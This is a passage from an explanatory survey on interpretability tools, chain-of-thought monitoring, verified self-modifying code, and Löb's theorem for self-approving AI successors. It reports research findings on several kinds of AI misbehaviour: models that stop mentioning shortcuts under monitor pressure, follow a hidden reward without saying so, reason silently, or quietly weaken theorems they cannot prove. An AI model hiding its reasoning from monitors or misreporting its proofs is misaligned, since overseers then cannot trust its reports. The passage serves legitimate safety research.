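|h<sub>i</sub> − ĥ<sub>i</sub>| ≤ δ for every entry i and every activation h in a given region,

where ĥ is the reconstruction and δ is the largest permitted error. The region includes the activations from the reworded sentences and all the points between them. Nobody can try infinitely many points, so a verifier calculates limits that hold for the whole region. A separate search looks for the worst error it can find. If the search finds an error of 0.5 and the verifier rules out anything above 0.8, the true worst case is somewhere in between.

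For GPT-2, both numbers grew in later layers, so the increase cannot be due only to the verifier overestimating the error. Ladner and Althoff consider the errors in those layers arguably too large for meaningful interpretation. They then retrained one autoencoder to keep its worst-case error low, which reduced the proven limit by about 90%, but they could still prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would survive every rewording.

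According to Ladner and Althoff, these guarantees are the first for this kind of interpretation of large language models. They cover one layer at a time, because the verifiers can't yet follow a region of inputs through a whole model. They also concern only numbers, so an autoencoder could rebuild every activation perfectly while people misunderstood what its "pathogen" feature responds to.

### Descriptions with invented details

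Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid the step of naming features, but their descriptions can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed NLAs at Anthropic, found that the descriptions contained false claims about the input text at a substantial rate. For one text about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

Most false claims were still related to the subject. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The team therefore reads the descriptions for repeated themes. But it could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, and no comparable check exists for a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

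*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a description can contain enough information to identify and rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a friend directed to "the haunted house next to the church" will find the right house whether or not it has a ghost. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds that the reconstruction score is nevertheless the main criterion users apply.

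Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried deleting individual claims from the descriptions. On average, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one did, but the effect was too noisy to be a good test of any single claim. They had more success in ruling out a private code between the two halves of the NLA. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information was in their ordinary meaning.

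More training may not help. In Anthropic's models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly level as the descriptions became more informative, while the quality of the writing declined. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that further training in three families of open models made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. It proposes training the NLA on the whole range of activations that fit a description, which slowed the growth of these details.

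Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on tasks an auditor might use them for, such as detecting that a hint had misled a model or that the model had made something up without saying so. Scores on every test rose early in training, but some fell when training went on for long. They reduced false claims and improved the results by extending the method, for example by giving the NLA activations from several layers and positions.

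### Useful without being complete

Defenders of these tools can accept most of this criticism. A reading can predict the effect of an intervention even if it is incomplete or only one of several possible readings. When researchers replaced a model's "Texas" features with "California" features, the model named Sacramento instead of Austin. That result would hold even if another autoencoder divided up the same activations differently.

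Interventions based on NLAs can pass a similar test. When researchers edited a description to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, the resulting change to the activations made the model produce more odd numbers than a random change did. The random change is a necessary comparison because almost any large disturbance might change a model's behaviour.

Planted flaws provide another kind of evidence, because the people marking the work know the answer the investigator is trying to find. AI agents with an NLA sometimes discovered that a model was exploiting its reward model, even without access to the training data. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data, because these agents looked mainly in the data from the later stages of training. They didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented research, because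 a search for "reward model" there found the relevant documents almost at once. NLAs also didn't help agents find significantly more of the model's individual odd habits. They seem most useful when an auditor has no data to search or is likely to search in the wrong place.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers need explicit rules for which conclusions each kind of evidence supports. For example, a probe that detects a grammatical property in a model's activations shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. If switching off a component changes the output, the component matters, but researchers may still not know what it does.

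Disabling part of a system can make that part look more or less important than it is. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts song immediately, but song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also upsets other circuits that depend on the region, which makes the region look essential for singing. When researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later parts of the model sometimes compensate, which makes the head look less important than it was.

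Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a component is supposed to do, then predicting what an intervention should and should not change. The Texas experiment fits this advice well. If the swapped features represent only the state, the answer should change to a city in California but still be a capital. "Sacramento" meets both conditions, whereas "Los Angeles" would have met only the first.

Hu and colleagues offer an argument, not an experiment, and their rules don't specify how much evidence is enough. The rules still help explain why the critics and the defenders can both be right, since the critics mostly show that lists of features are neither unique nor stable, while the defenders' best evidence concerns particular behaviours that someone has deliberately changed.

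### Why the written steps may not be the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it without any training in interpretability, but it may not be an accurate record of how the model reached the answer.

Sometimes the written reasoning does contribute to the answer. A model runs through its layers once for each token, which limits how many successive steps it can perform in a single pass. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and use them later, as a person uses scrap paper.

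On easier problems, the model may compute the answer in its layers before it writes anything. The written steps can then be a plausible justification for an answer it would have given anyway. Training doesn't necessarily correct this. If it rewards only the final answer, a true account and an invented one get the same reward when they lead to the same answer. In the experiment with even numbers, the model followed the reward and never mentioned it.

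Written reasoning can still be useful to a monitor, often another AI model, that reads it for signs of misbehaviour. The monitor can notice a stated plan to cheat even if the explanation is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommended this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later study, found that monitors did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually more revealing.

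### When training makes the reasoning less informative

Written reasoning is fragile partly because training can change it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways training might make it less informative, including pressure from a monitor and accidentally letting the reasoning affect the grading.

If a model is penalised whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and training reinforces both equally. Counting only the mentions could therefore overstate how much the model has improved, and a monitor that reads the reasoning could report fewer shortcuts while becoming worse at detecting them.

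Keeping the reasoning out of the grading may not be enough. The same model produces both the reasoning and the graded answer, so habits it learns for the answer can spread to the reasoning. In the paper's experiments, another cause is a reward that doesn't match what the developers wanted.

### Reasoning without writing it down

A second threat comes from models that need fewer written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, measured models' ability to solve problems without any written reasoning and to control what their written reasoning contains, both of which could make monitoring harder.

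The first ability improved as perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The first stage of training is meant to lower perplexity, so ordinary progress tends to make written reasoning less necessary. Some changes to a model's design have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link and calls on all leading developers to publish their figures.

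The evidence on models' ability to control their written reasoning has shifted. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at it, and that this ability declined with more training after the first stage. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can strengthen it.

Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning honestly, and one that can control its reasoning may not tend to hide anything. But tests of monitoring itself also suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, states that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models did. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests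 leading models before their release, reports in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

Developers may be able to reverse part of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It uses neither labels nor a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example through training against a monitor, and all three improved.

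The method shares a weakness with NLAs. Reasoning can be a good guide to what a model will do and still be wrong about why. This is acceptable when the reasoning is used only to warn of harmful output, but not when it is used to find the cause.

### What a reading can support

At present, internal readings and written chains of thought are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses to test. For example, NLA descriptions led researchers to the faulty training data behind a model's unexpected answers in Russian.

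A reading combined with a well-designed intervention can sometimes support a causal claim about one behaviour, such as that a model used Texas as a step towards "Austin". The claim applies to the prompts researchers tested and perhaps to similar ones, but not necessarily to every geography question.

Finding nothing is much weaker evidence than finding something. Paulo and Belrose's results give little reason to think that any one autoencoder provides a complete list of a model's features. They mention the hope that such a list might let researchers check that a model will never lie. NLAs are also slow. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply them to every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so an auditor has to sample and may miss the passage that matters.

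## Proving things about machine code that rewrites itself

The processor's manual gives each machine instruction one exact meaning, whereas two good tools can disagree about what a neural network's activations mean. This exactness makes it possible to prove things about machine code, even code that changes its own instructions, as long as the proof tracks the changes.

Self-modification doesn't let a computer calculate anything new. A program that never changes can treat a self-modifying program as data, carry out its instructions one by one, and overwrite any of them when the self-modifying program requires it. The results are the same as if the self-modifying program had run directly, except for timing and other hardware details, which some programmers use. *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code* (2026) describes programs that repeatedly alter themselves while computing checksums of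 their own code and rely partly on timing to detect interference.

### Where programs change their own code

Every computer runs code that it has only just written into memory. At startup, a boot loader copies the operating system from the disk and jumps to it. A dynamic linker connects a program to shared libraries by filling in addresses that nobody knew when the program was written. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates a program into machine code while the program is running, as browsers do to make web pages fast. *Code Validation for Modern OS Kernels* describes how the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, patches its own code while loading and afterwards. An attacker could abuse some of these mechanisms to make changes that are hard to detect.

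Malware writers use self-modification to hide malicious code. *On the Semantics of Self-Unpacking Malware Code* (Debray, Coogan and Townsend) explains that malware usually arrives packed or encrypted, then decrypts its harmful part in memory and runs it, so someone who inspects the file sees mostly scrambled bytes.

*Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (2019) points out that an instruction that writes to memory is self-modifying only if its target holds code. Changing just two bits of that code can turn an addition into a subtraction. On the x86-64 processors in most PCs, the byte 03 (in hexadecimal) stands for a kind of addition and 2B for the matching subtraction.

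### A condition before and a condition after

The usual way to prove things about programs uses Hoare triples, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. A triple {P} C {Q} means that if condition P is true before code C runs, then condition Q is true afterwards. For example:

{x = 5} add 1 to x {x = 6}

Triples can be chained when the condition after one piece of code is the condition before the next. If a second instruction also adds 1 to x, its triple is {x = 6} add 1 to x {x = 7}, so the two instructions together take x from 5 to 7.

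Chaining can fail if the code changes. Suppose instruction A writes the byte 2B over the first byte of instruction B, which was 03, so that B now subtracts 1 from x instead of adding it. A doesn't touch x, so {x = 5} A {x = 5} is true. {x = 5} B {x = 6} is also true for B as the programmer wrote it. Chaining them gives a final value of 6, but the computer gets 4. The error comes from assuming that B is still the same instruction when it runs.

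A National Science Foundation grant description (2007) stated that existing formal methods all made this assumption. That was nearly right, but in 1991 Gerth had proposed treating all code as data, though only for a toy language and a few small examples.

### Putting the code inside the state

In 2007, Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg dropped the assumption by including the program's own bytes in the conditions. In the example, the triples become:

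{x = 5 and B starts with 03} A {x = 5 and B starts with 2B}

{x = 5 and B starts with 2B} B {x = 4 and B starts with 2B}

These chain correctly and give 4. The triple for addition no longer fits, because it requires B to start with 03.

Listing every byte in every condition would be impractical for a long program. Separation logic avoids this with the symbol ∗. P ∗ R means that P and R are true of separate parts of the computer's state. If {P} C {Q} is true, then so is {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R} for any R, because C changes nothing outside the part that P describes, including any code stored there. A proof about one instruction therefore needs to mention only the memory and registers (the processor's own small stores for numbers) that the instruction uses.

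Myreen (2010), in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, compares his work with that of Cai and his colleagues, who allow different blocks of code to occupy the same addresses at different times, as long as a suitable block is present whenever the program reaches it. They used Coq, a program for checking formal proofs, to prove many small examples correct, including some that generate code as they run. But none was a full JIT compiler, and the proofs guarantee only that a program gives the right result if it finishes, not that it finishes.

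### When the processor runs an old copy

Cai and his colleagues also left out the instruction cache, a small, fast store where a processor keeps copies of instructions it is likely to run. After A changes B in memory, the cache may still hold the old B. The processor would then still add, and x would end up as 6.

Myreen's model of the processor therefore has both a memory and a cache. Ordinary reads and writes use only the memory, while the processor looks for its next instruction in the cache first. Before each instruction, the cache may drop any of its copies and load any others from memory. No real cache could do all of this, but a theorem that holds for every cache update the model allows also holds for the updates that really happen.

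Code, in this system, is simply data that is safe to run, which means that the cache holds no outdated copy of it. Intel's manual requires a jump between changing code and running it but is vague about which jumps are enough. Myreen assumed as little as possible, so only one kind of jump clears the cache in his model, a jump to an address in a register. Its triple is roughly

{eax = v ∗ pc = p ∗ d is data} jump to eax {eax = v ∗ pc = v ∗ d is code},

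where eax is a register, d is a block of bytes that the program has permission to run, and pc is the program counter, the address of the next instruction. The jump moves the program counter from p to v and makes d safe to run.

### A compiler for eight instructions

Myreen used this logic to build what he believed was the first verified JIT compiler on a realistic model of self-modifying machine code. It compiles a tiny language that works on a stack of numbers with the newest on top. The language's eight instructions push a constant from 0 to 127, remove the top number, subtract, swap the top two numbers, jump, jump if the top two are equal, jump if the top number is smaller than the second, and stop.

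His example program finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. A programmer can write it in eleven characters, `=6<4-j0sj0.`, which stand for seven instructions.

| Position | Instruction | Bytes of machine code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | If the top two are equal, jump to 6 | 8 |
| 1 | If the top is smaller than the second, jump to 4 | 8 |
| 2 | Subtract the second from the top | 2 |
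| 3 | Jump to 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Swap the top two | 2 |
| 5 | Jump to 0 | 5 |
| 6 | Stop | 2 |

Suppose the stack has 12 on top and 18 below it. Since 12 is smaller, the program swaps them to get 18 and 12, then subtracts to get 6 and 12. It swaps again to get 12 and 6, and subtracts to get 6 and 6. The numbers are now equal, so it stops with 6 on top.

The compiler translates each kind of instruction in a fixed way. A swap, for example, always becomes the two bytes 87 07. Jumps are harder because their machine code contains the distance to the destination, which depends on the lengths of the instructions in between. Myreen writes that the proof method helped him find off-by-one errors in these distances early.

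The main part of the proof is an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout a run. It links the state of the source program to the state of the processor. The top of the stack must be in eax and the rest in memory, the correct translation of the whole program must be in memory, and the program counter must point to the translation of the current instruction. Myreen proved that if the invariant holds before one source instruction, the processor always reaches a state where it holds before the next. By induction, it holds for runs of any length.

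He also needed machine code for the compiler itself. He wrote functions in the language of the proof checker HOL4, and a tool turned them into machine code along with a proof that the code computes the same functions.

The final theorem covers any program in this language that reaches "stop" from a given starting stack. If the program's text is in memory and there is enough room for the translation, the compiler will translate the program, run the translation and finish with the stack that the language's rules require. The theorem doesn't apply to runs that never stop. For instance, the example program subtracts 0 from 5 forever if it starts with 5 on top of 0. The theorem also doesn't show that the example computes greatest common divisors, because the translation would reproduce any mistake in the program.

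The theorem also covers only the machine code. One test run printed in the article gives 5 as the greatest common divisor of 135 and 345, but the right answer is 15. The mistake probably arose in the small unverified C program that passed in the numbers, or in copying out the result.

The verified compiler was still fast. On the numbers 2 and 200,000,000, it took 0.128 seconds, compared with 0.127 seconds for an ordinary compiled C program.

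### Code that alters the code that called it

The compiler described so far writes all the new code before any of it runs. Myreen's second version translates each part of a program only when the program first needs it, so it has to change code already in use.

At the start, the compiler translates only position 0 of the example. The resulting code compares the two numbers and then has to continue at position 1 or position 6, neither of which exists yet as machine code. In place of each missing jump, the compiler puts five bytes that store the target position in a register and call the compiler. Since 12 and 18 differ, the code calls the compiler for position 1. The compiler translates position 1, then overwrites the five bytes that called it with a five-byte jump directly to the new code. The next time round the loop, the program jumps straight there. The call for position 6 stays in place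 until the numbers are equal. If they are equal from the start, the compiler never translates positions 1 to 5.

The machine code in memory therefore depends on the input, so the invariant has to allow different translations. It requires every jump to be either a request to the compiler or a direct jump to the address that the compiler has recorded for that position. The example program has six such jumps, which allows up to 64 combinations once the whole program has been translated. The proof doesn't need to check each combination, because each change turns one permitted form into the other and leaves the rest of the code unchanged.

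### From eight instructions to JavaScript

JIT compilers in browsers are much more complicated than Myreen's, and attackers often target them. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) cites a Microsoft finding that about 45% of the vulnerabilities recorded since 2019 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, were related to its JIT compilers.

Part of the danger comes from the compiler's guesses about what data the code will receive. If an addition has only ever received whole numbers, the compiler produces fast code for whole numbers, with a guard that checks the inputs each time. If the check fails, the engine returns to a slower interpreter. Compilers also remove guards that seem unnecessary. If they remove one by mistake, the code may treat a number as a memory address, which can let an attacker read or change the browser's memory.

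Researchers have verified several parts of this problem since 2010. According to Ebner, Jitawa (2011) was a complete Lisp system whose JIT compiler was proved correct down to machine code, but the compiler made no guesses. CoreJIT (2021) made guesses, and its developers proved that compilation preserves a program's meaning. However, they assumed without proof that the last step, from assembly language to the bytes in memory, was correct.

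Ebner's SafeJIT is a small JavaScript engine that also generates code based on guesses. A Lean proof shows that its executables for two kinds of processor never crash on any input. In the proof's model, a crash is any state from which the program has no permitted next step, such as when it has tried to use memory it doesn't own. The theorem covers all machine code the engine could generate.

To prove this, Ebner's project used a second version of the compiler, written as a function in Lean. One part of the proof shows that this function produces safe code for every valid program and every possible record of past types. Another part shows that the real compiler produces the same code as the function. Some of the compiler's guesses need no proof. For example, an analysis predicts which variables in a loop will always hold whole numbers, but the generated code checks these predictions, so a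 wrong one only makes the program slower.

SafeJIT's guarantee is weaker than Myreen's, although its language is much larger. SafeJIT could calculate 2 + 2 as 5 without violating its theorem. SafeJIT also leaves out much of JavaScript, and its compiler is far simpler than the most advanced browser compilers, where most of the bugs occur.

SafeJIT also avoids the hardest part of Myreen's second compiler because it never patches code that is already in use. It writes new code into fresh memory and makes that memory read-only before running the code. Data that may change, such as where an object's properties are stored, stays outside the code.

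The first model of the computer left out the instruction cache, and the proof succeeded. Ebner then asked an AI agent based on a different language model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it pointed out the omission. When the model of the computer was changed to require a successful cache flush before any new code could run, the proof failed, because SafeJIT requested the flush without checking whether it worked. SafeJIT now discards the new code if the flush fails.

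### When new code follows no known scheme

Myreen's and Ebner's proofs work because every program their compilers could generate follows a known scheme. Each source instruction has a small set of possible translations, so the proofs can cover an unlimited number of programs by dealing with these translations one at a time.

A language model that edits an agent's code has no such scheme, because its next edit could produce almost any program. A compiler's output also has a ready-made specification, since it should do whatever the source program does. But people usually want an edited agent to behave differently from the old one, so somebody has to specify the new behaviour. Even with a specification, no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it complies.

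One alternative is to analyse each new program automatically and accept that the analysis will sometimes be inconclusive. A common technique, abstract interpretation, tracks a range of possible values instead of a single one. Suppose x is between 0 and 10, and the next instruction begins with either 03 or 2B, so it either adds or subtracts 1. Adding gives 1 to 11 and subtracting gives −1 to 9, so the analyser records −1 to 11. If the program then uses x as a position in a list numbered from 0 to 11, the analyser has to warn that x might be −1, even if the program never actually subtracts.

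Self-modifying code makes such losses of precision more serious. Analysers of ordinary programs start from a map of which instructions can follow which, but self-modifying code has no such map in advance. If the analyser loses track of the byte that begins the next instruction, it may be unable to tell what the program does next. Packed malware is designed to cause this problem, since its instructions appear only after decryption.

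French researchers have nonetheless built an analyser for self-modifying programs and proved in Coq that its conclusions hold for every run. They tried it on several of the examples by Cai, Shao and Vaynberg. The analyser proves memory safety, meaning that a program uses only memory it is allowed to use, without a person having to write a proof for each program. It can fail to reach a conclusion about a program that is safe.

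### Code that arrives with its own proof

Another approach leaves the difficult work to whoever supplies the code. Necula and Lee proposed it in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* so that an operating system could run fast machine code from untrusted sources. Necula (1997) developed the idea further in *Proof-Carrying Code*.

The user of the code first publishes a safety policy, a precise set of rules about what a program may do. The producer writes a program and a proof that it follows the rules, and sends both. The user's computer works out from the program it received what needs to be proved, and checks that the proof establishes this. Finding a proof can be slow and may need human help, but checking it is quick and mechanical. Once the proof passes, the program can run any number of times without further safety checks.

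Necula's main example is a program that adds up the numbers in a list. The computer represents an empty list as 0 and any other list as the address of its first item. The policy allows the program to read from a list's address only if the list isn't empty. The program tests for 0 before each read, so the statement to prove is "if r is a list and r is not 0, then r is an address the program may read". This follows directly from the policy.

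If an attacker deletes the test for 0, the user's computer derives a different statement, "if r is a list, then r is an address the program may read". This is false for an empty list, so the old proof fails and no valid proof exists. Some changes will still pass, such as one that makes the program return the wrong total. But any program that passes is safe under the policy, whoever wrote or altered it. The user needs to trust only the policy and the software that checks programs against it.

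This seems better suited to changes written by a language model, because the new program doesn't have to follow a known scheme. A self-modifying system would have to submit every new version for checking before running it. Writing so many proofs once looked impractical, but AI agents wrote all of SafeJIT in four weeks, including about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean. Ebner contributed about 180 prompts, many just telling the agents to continue. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to prove one stage of a compiler correct.

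*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) warns that the main risk now is the AI proving the wrong theorem. An assistant that can't prove a theorem might quietly weaken it or add a condition, and the proof checker would accept the result. In SafeJIT, the same agent wrote the proofs and the model of the computer, and that model left out the instruction cache.

Proof-carrying code reduces this risk because the user sets the policy and works out what needs proving. A self-modifying system would therefore need to keep its policy and proof checker in a trusted core that it can't change. This is feasible for memory safety, which takes only a few rules to define, but it is much harder to write a policy that accepts a new version of an agent only if that version is better than the old one.

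## Systems that must prove a change is good before making it

Proof-carrying code can stop a self-modifying system from breaking a fixed safety rule. A more ambitious idea is to let a system change any part of itself, including its rules, as long as it first proves the change is an improvement. This idea is mostly theoretical, and a theorem from 1955 limits what it can achieve.

### The Gödel machine

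*Gödel Machines* (2003), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a design he named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with two programs running side by side. One interacts with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and can be fairly crude. The other searches for proofs.

The proof searcher starts from axioms, statements it may assume without proof. They describe what each hardware instruction does to memory, what the machine's initial code is, which events bring rewards or penalties, and what the designer knows about the environment, which may be only a set of possible probabilities. The axioms also define utility, usually as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime. The machine's code can include a description of itself without circularity, since programmers can write a program that prints its own text.

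The searcher looks for a program that would change the machine, together with a proof of a "target theorem" about that program:

utility if the machine runs the change at time t > utility if it doesn't.

The time t is slightly in the future because checking takes time. If t is too close when the check ends, the machine doesn't make the change. Otherwise it runs the program, which can rewrite almost anything, including the proof searcher and the axioms. The program can also replace the definition of utility, but only if the new definition is better by the old one's standard.

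The machine can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of logic or recording something it has observed in its own memory, so it can't write an invalid step. It finds proofs by trying programs that write them, and it gives shorter programs more time. With ten possible instructions, a program three instructions long gets about a thousandth of the time, while one with 100 instructions gets a share of 1/10<sup>100</sup>. Schmidhuber proved that this search is as fast as possible apart from a constant factor, but for the longer program the constant is about 10<sup>100</sup>. To find proofs that need such long programs, the machine would first have to find a short proof that justifies improving its searcher.

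### What the optimality claim means

Schmidhuber also proved that every change the machine makes is "globally optimal", which is a weaker claim than it sounds. Suppose a machine has 100 steps left and earns 1 point per step. It finds a change that takes 10 steps to install, during which it earns nothing, and then earns 2 points per step, for a total of 180 points instead of 100. But if it searches for 5 more steps, it will find a change that also takes 10 steps to install and then earns 3 points per step, for a total of 5 + 85 × 3 = 260 points. The target theorem for the first change is false because "not running it" includes everything the machine would do later, so the machine doesn't make that change.

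The theorem therefore compares a change only with carrying on as before. It doesn't show that the resulting program is the best possible one, or even a good one. It also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't lead to a contradiction. But the axioms need to be true as well, because even a consistent set can include a false axiom that leads to a valid proof that a harmful change is good.

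Some good changes may be impossible to prove good. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms and rules that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided a program can list the axioms. Schmidhuber replies that if there is no proof that a change is useful, people can't do much either. But people often adopt a change because it worked when they tried it.

### Why a system cannot vouch for its own proofs

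A designer can assume that the machine's axioms are consistent, but the machine can't prove it, because a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem). Martin Löb extended this in 1955. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if A is provable, then A is true", it can already prove A.

The proof, which Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out in symbols, goes roughly as follows:

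1. Suppose the system proves "if A is provable, then A".
2. Construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then A".
3. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. Together with L, this gives a proof of A. So if L is provable, A is provable.
4. By step 1, A is then true. The system has now proved "if L is provable, then A", which is L itself.
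5. Since L is provable, the system can prove that it is, and A follows from L.

Let A be "0 = 1". A system that proves "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" must also prove 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

Löb's theorem can also lead a program that reasons about its own choices to make a bad one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a program that can take either $5 or $10 and keeps what it takes. The program searches for a proof that it would get more by taking the $5. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let A be "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If A were provable, the program would find the proof and take the $5. Both halves of A would then be true, the first because the program gets the $5 it takes, and the second because in logic an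 "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The program can therefore prove "if A is provable, then A", so by Löb's theorem it can prove A, and it takes the $5. The Gödel machine seems to avoid this problem, because its target theorem compares two states of memory that differ in one bit, not two claims about what the machine will do.

### Approving a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied Löb's theorem to systems that build or become other systems. The paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI safety. "Tiling" refers to a sequence of similar systems in which each approves the next, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

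Suppose a machine may act only after proving, in a formal system S, that the action will achieve its goal. Building a faster successor that follows the same rule is itself an action, so the machine must first prove that the successor's actions will achieve the goal. From the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will take an action only if S proves that the action achieves the goal. It must then prove, for every action the successor might take, that if S proves the action achieves the goal, the action does achieve it.

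By Löb's theorem, S allows this step only for actions that S can already prove to be good. The machine would therefore have to work out its successor's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. Adding the step to S as a general axiom about S's own proofs would make S inconsistent.

A machine can get around this problem for a limited number of generations by giving each successor weaker axioms. Let S₀ be the basic system, and let S₁ be S₀ plus the axiom that whatever S₀ proves is true. A machine that uses S₁ can approve a successor that uses S₀, because S₁ doesn't have to prove that its own theorems are true. In the same way, a machine that uses S₂ can approve one that uses S₁, and so on. A machine that starts with S₁₀ can therefore have only ten generations of successors, from S₉ down to S₀, and the last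 can't approve another this way. Each generation can also prove less than the one before. For example, S₁ can prove that S₀ is consistent, but S₀ can't.

### Acting on a proof at second hand

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) begins with an easier case, in which the second machine only proves theorems. Suppose a machine may press a button once it has proved A, and an assistant that also uses S reports that it has proved A. The machine can infer that A is provable, but not that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can already infer that the check will succeed.

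Letting the machine act on a proof of "A is provable" fails if it proves "either A is true or A is provable" but can't prove either half. Weaver solves this by adding a property, "assertible", to the system. The system may infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". Without that general rule, the system can prove that all its theorems are assertible and not run into Löb's theorem. A rule outside the logic then lets the machine act on any statement it has proved to be assertible.

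Weaver proved that this is safe if the axioms of S are true statements of arithmetic, because no false statement of arithmetic can then be proved assertible. Consistency is not enough, so people still have to vouch from outside the system that the axioms are true. For example, if S is arithmetic plus the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent, S is still consistent, but the enlarged system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every statement is then assertible, so the machine would have permission to take any action on its list.

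A successor that acts by itself is harder to approve, because the machine has to endorse all of the successor's future judgements at once. One option is to let the successor think but not act. Weaver suggests that for a machine that changes itself, this could mean putting some of its code off limits, which amounts to a trusted core.

If the successor must act, Weaver has each machine prove that success is assertible a certain number of times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal is achieved". Each machine's number is one smaller than its predecessor's. With ordinary numbers, a line that starts at 1,000 has to end, just as the line of weaker axioms does. Weaver instead leaves the numbers unspecified and adds an endless list of axioms, each stating only that one number is one more than the next. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these axioms, but no contradiction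 follows because any proof uses only finitely many of them. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to continue the line forever without the axioms becoming too weak, but Weaver considers those nonstandard too and doubts that the problem, as currently posed, has a standard solution.

### Setting a horizon or changing the logic

A system that needs only a limited number of successors can use ordinary numbers. If 1,000 generations are enough, its designers can start it with S₁₀₀₀. But they have to choose the limit in advance, and a system that replaced itself every minute would reach 1,000 generations in under 17 hours.

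A deadline also prevents the opposite mistake, which is trusting successors too easily. Suppose a machine must eventually press a button. It reasons that tomorrow's version will act only in ways that lead to the button being pressed, so it can leave the job until tomorrow. If every version reasons like this, none presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. With a deadline, the version that runs on the last day has to press it.

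Limits on time and memory don't remove the obstacle by themselves, since a version of Löb's theorem applies to reasoners with bounded resources. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes avoiding the problems of infinite sets by using only finite ones, which he considers adequate for a finite universe. A machine could then, in principle, check every case instead of proving a general rule, but even Pomerleau's tiny camera images had far too many cases to check.

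Ahrenbach changes the logic instead. Standard logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true. Many also assume or imply that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows, and the agent "knows" every statement. Ahrenbach presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid this.

These may be better models of how people reason, but they don't help a machine that acts on formal proofs, for which "provable" takes the place of "known". A system that includes ordinary arithmetic can construct self-referential sentences and confirm its own proofs, so the designer can't simply drop the assumptions that lead to Löb's theorem.

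### Probabilities instead of proofs

Perhaps a machine could do without certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

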